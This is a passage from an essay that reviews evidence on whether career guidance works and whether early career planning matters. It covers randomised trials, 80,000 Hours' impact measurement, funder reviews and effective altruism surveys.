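Shorter programmes may achieve less. *Unlocking young women’s potential?* (2026) reports a randomised trial with more than 6,000 mostly female students in Indian cities. Ten hours of career exploration improved their planning and led them to give more weight to their own interests, but the researchers found no evidence that they invested more in education or skills in the medium term. The results may differ from Canada's because the programme was shorter, or because families and social expectations left the students less free to act on what they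 had learned. A longer follow-up might show more, but in Canada an effect was already visible when the students enrolled at college.

*Career Academies* (Kemple and Willner, 2008) reports another long-term success, from a randomised trial at nine American high schools. Students who worked closely with employers during their last two years earned 11% more at age 26 than the control group. The programme combined study with work experience, so the result supports getting early experience more than getting advice.

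Studies that follow ordinary teenagers into adulthood also tend to support guidance. *Career guidance has never been more important to young people* (2022), an Educaweb interview about such research at the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), reports that guidance can be expected to help young people do better early on. It also notes that researchers must rely on the questions surveys asked many years ago. A 15-year-old who visits employers and thinks about careers may also be better organised or have more helpful parents than her classmates, which could explain much of her later success. The Canadian trial is more convincing because it assigned the workshops at random.

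### How 80,000 Hours measures its results

80,000 Hours has no comparable trial of its own advice, and has mostly relied on asking people what it changed. In an early survey, it asked respondents whether it had caused them to change their career plans significantly, adding "Please be brutally honest". About a third (66 of 205) said yes. Staff then judged which of these changes were big enough to count, and 80,000 Hours (2014) said this step was liable to bias. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) defined a significant plan change as a 20% shift in plans plausibly attributable to the organisation, and counted 107 by the end of 2013.

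A plan to work on a problem can fail at several points, and someone who carries it out might have done so anyway. In a later review, 80,000 Hours therefore sorted the changes by the counterfactual impact it expected from each, which required more judgement. In 2019, in a passage quoted by Stumpe and adkuk, the organisation admitted that it had been "overly credulous" about people's claims that it had permanently changed their careers. It had especially overestimated its effect on people with existing ties to effective altruism, because other influences were already pushing them the same way. Cotra's interviews that year were one attempt to check such claims, and they suggested an overstatement by a factor of two.

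By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 plan changes, by then defined as major decisions that people say they might not have made without it. It estimated that the true number was closer to 2,000, because it hears about only a fraction of them. The share of these decisions that people would have made anyway is unknown. If it were half, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 302 of the tracked changes, or about 1,000 of the estimated total.

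Advice also takes years to show results. 80,000 Hours estimates that people change their plans one to four years after the main year in which they use its services. By that estimate, most of the plan changes among people who first used its advice after it shifted to AGI in 2025 will come between 2026 and 2029. Until then, its record mostly shows how well its older, broader advice worked.

Some planned career changes never happen. High Impact Professionals, which runs similar programmes for people already in work, recently removed a small number of career transitions from its totals because they had not happened. Organisations that count a change when someone announces it need to check later whether it happened.

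The newest figures rely more on employers' reports. For its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 91 employers about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements. Among the 45 employers with usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates came from the job board. The employers also reported more weak applicants than in 2024.

Employers have less reason than grateful users to exaggerate how much 80,000 Hours helped. But while they know where a candidate saw an advertisement, they don't know whether she would have seen it elsewhere. Employers who hired someone through the job board may also have been more willing to respond. 80,000 Hours thinks its count of placements is too low because many go unreported, and it is probably right about the raw number. However, the count includes fellowships, scholarships and volunteer posts, so it overstates how many people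 found permanent jobs.

The effect of headhunting is easier to judge, because 80,000 Hours can check whether an employer already knew about a candidate. From 2023 to mid-2025, it carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. Without the search, the employer might still have found somebody else nearly as good. Some placements from recent searches would not have happened yet, so the final rate should be higher.

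Users rated advising calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness in 2024. The rating has hardly changed since 2020, when it was 5.91. This suggests that people felt the calls were worth their time, but a call could be friendly and reassuring without leading to a better decision. People who later spent years failing to enter the field might rate their calls lower now.

80,000 Hours says its latest full review is more positive than it would have been with more time, because problems are harder to write about clearly. The review does report that the organisation spent $4.8 million on online advertising and sponsored videos over two and a half years, then concluded that the advertisements weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, even though it could have kept buying newsletter subscribers to show growth.

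### What funders can see

80,000 Hours' main outside reviewer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is also its main funder. When 80,000 Hours sought donations in late 2023, Open Philanthropy had already covered 80% of its general budget. A funder has good reason to find out whether its money is wasted, and it can see personal details that an organisation can't publish, but it also has reason to think well of its past decisions. Open Philanthropy told 80,000 Hours that, according to a 2023 survey, 80,000 Hours had influenced about the same share of respondents as before, but Open Philanthropy had not published the results at the time.

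The measures organisations choose for themselves can also shape what funders reward. Coefficient Giving reports in *Going Bigger* that the career organisations it supports did better than expected on career changes and changes of plan. If grants depend on such counts, organisations benefit from searching harder for successes than for people who gave up. A funder could correct for this by finding out what happened to each of 100 randomly chosen past users.

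Putting a money value on results does not make career programmes easy to compare. After another round of grants to such programmes, Coefficient Giving calculated an average modelled social return of roughly 5,500 times the money it gave, though it called the estimates early and uncertain. Stumpe and adkuk's figure for Animal Advocacy Careers was 2.6. Coefficient Giving estimated the social value of what people go on to do, while Stumpe and adkuk valued an extra worker at a tenth of a salary. The gap therefore reflects the choice of assumptions much more than any difference in the quality of advice.

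### What people in the field remember

Some surveys ask people who already work on a problem what led them to it. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed around 200 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in *longtermist* problems, which are those that could affect the long-run future, including existential risks. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the funder mostly invited people whose careers it or its advisers expected to do an unusual amount of good.

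When asked about the few largest influences on their impact, respondents gave about 40% of the credit to organisations and 30% to particular people they had talked to. They gave about 15% to books, articles and other content, and about 10% to local groups and online discussion. 80,000 Hours was among the seven organisations, groups and writers that did consistently well across different measures. The credit was spread much more evenly than it would have been if a few efforts had more than a hundred times the effect of the rest, which Rose had thought plausible.

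Open Philanthropy asked people in several ways what had been important in their career paths, and the answers depended on how it asked. 80,000 Hours reports that it ranked second when respondents assigned influence to items on a list, but fourth when they named their top four influences themselves. A list reminds people of influences they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to credit a familiar name. The rankings gave more weight to respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy considered more valuable, so they depend partly on its opinion of each person.

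The 2024 EA Survey was open to a much wider group. According to 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents said the organization was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, more than chose any other factor. Asked what had most increased their ability to do good, 34% chose 80,000 Hours, second only to personal connections. 80,000 Hours also sends many people to the survey, and the share who chose it fell when researchers removed those people from an earlier round.

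80,000 Hours' own users naturally give it more credit. In its 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents said it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruist resource, but 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced them too. Three organisations could each report the same career change as a success if the person had read the guide, gone to a conference and taken a course.

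Both the broader survey and Open Philanthropy's survey suggest that conversations matter a lot. Personal contacts may especially help people turn interest into work, because contacts can recommend them for jobs. But people who stay in a field also make more friends there, so their contacts may partly result from their success. The student can test this with little effort by asking five people for a conversation.

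### Remembering the right age to start

Respondents to Rose's survey had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age for them. This is limited support for starting early, because the survey included few people who heard the ideas and left, and none who rejected them at once. Someone who first came across AI risk at 16, found it frightening and never wanted to think about it again would not have been invited.

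The survey also can't show whether hearing the ideas early makes someone more likely to end up in the field. About 9% of respondents had heard them by 16, but nobody knows what share of everyone who ever hears of them does so by that age. If that share is only 2%, people who heard early are heavily overrepresented among respondents, and if it is 20%, they are underrepresented.

Respondents may also overestimate how receptive they would have been at 16. They know that the ideas eventually appealed to them, so they can easily imagine agreeing sooner. Hearing about the ideas four years earlier would rarely have given them four more years of work, since most would still have been at school. It could have helped them choose a different degree or spend their summers differently, which is the benefit early planning is supposed to bring.

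Rose thinks that most of the influences the survey recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, before most of today's AI safety entry programmes existed. Open Philanthropy tried to focus on people influenced since mid-2017, but many of those it surveyed had been influenced earlier. The results are therefore a poor guide to which course or fellowship would help someone now.

People also join later than the emphasis on students might suggest. Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey first got involved at a median age of 24 and an average age of nearly 27, and the average has been rising. Some had probably heard of the ideas years before. Even so, a student without a plan at 22 isn't late compared with the people already involved.

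### Starting early or only receiving advice?

The Canadian trial bears most directly on starting early. It gave teenagers guidance before an important decision and followed them for more than a decade. The Indian trial also tested early guidance, but its result was less encouraging. The American trial tested early contact with employers. None of the three offered the same help to one group early and another group later, so they can't separate the benefit of getting guidance at 16 from the benefit of getting it at all.

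The animal advocacy trials, the meta-analyses and 80,000 Hours' results concern receiving advice at whatever age people happened to seek it, so even if every effect they report were real, they would not show that a student should have asked for advice two years sooner. Open Philanthropy's survey is about age, but it relies on what successful people wish had happened. Malamud's comparison of England and Scotland examined timing, but it tested early commitment to a subject, not early planning.

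To test whether the timing of career planning matters, a university could invite a random half of its first-year students to a careers workshop now and the rest to the same workshop in their final year. It could then compare the two groups' jobs five years after graduation. Both groups would get the same advice, so any lasting difference would come from when they got it. The results would take about eight years, and many people deciding whether to plan early for work on AI safety expect to need them sooner.
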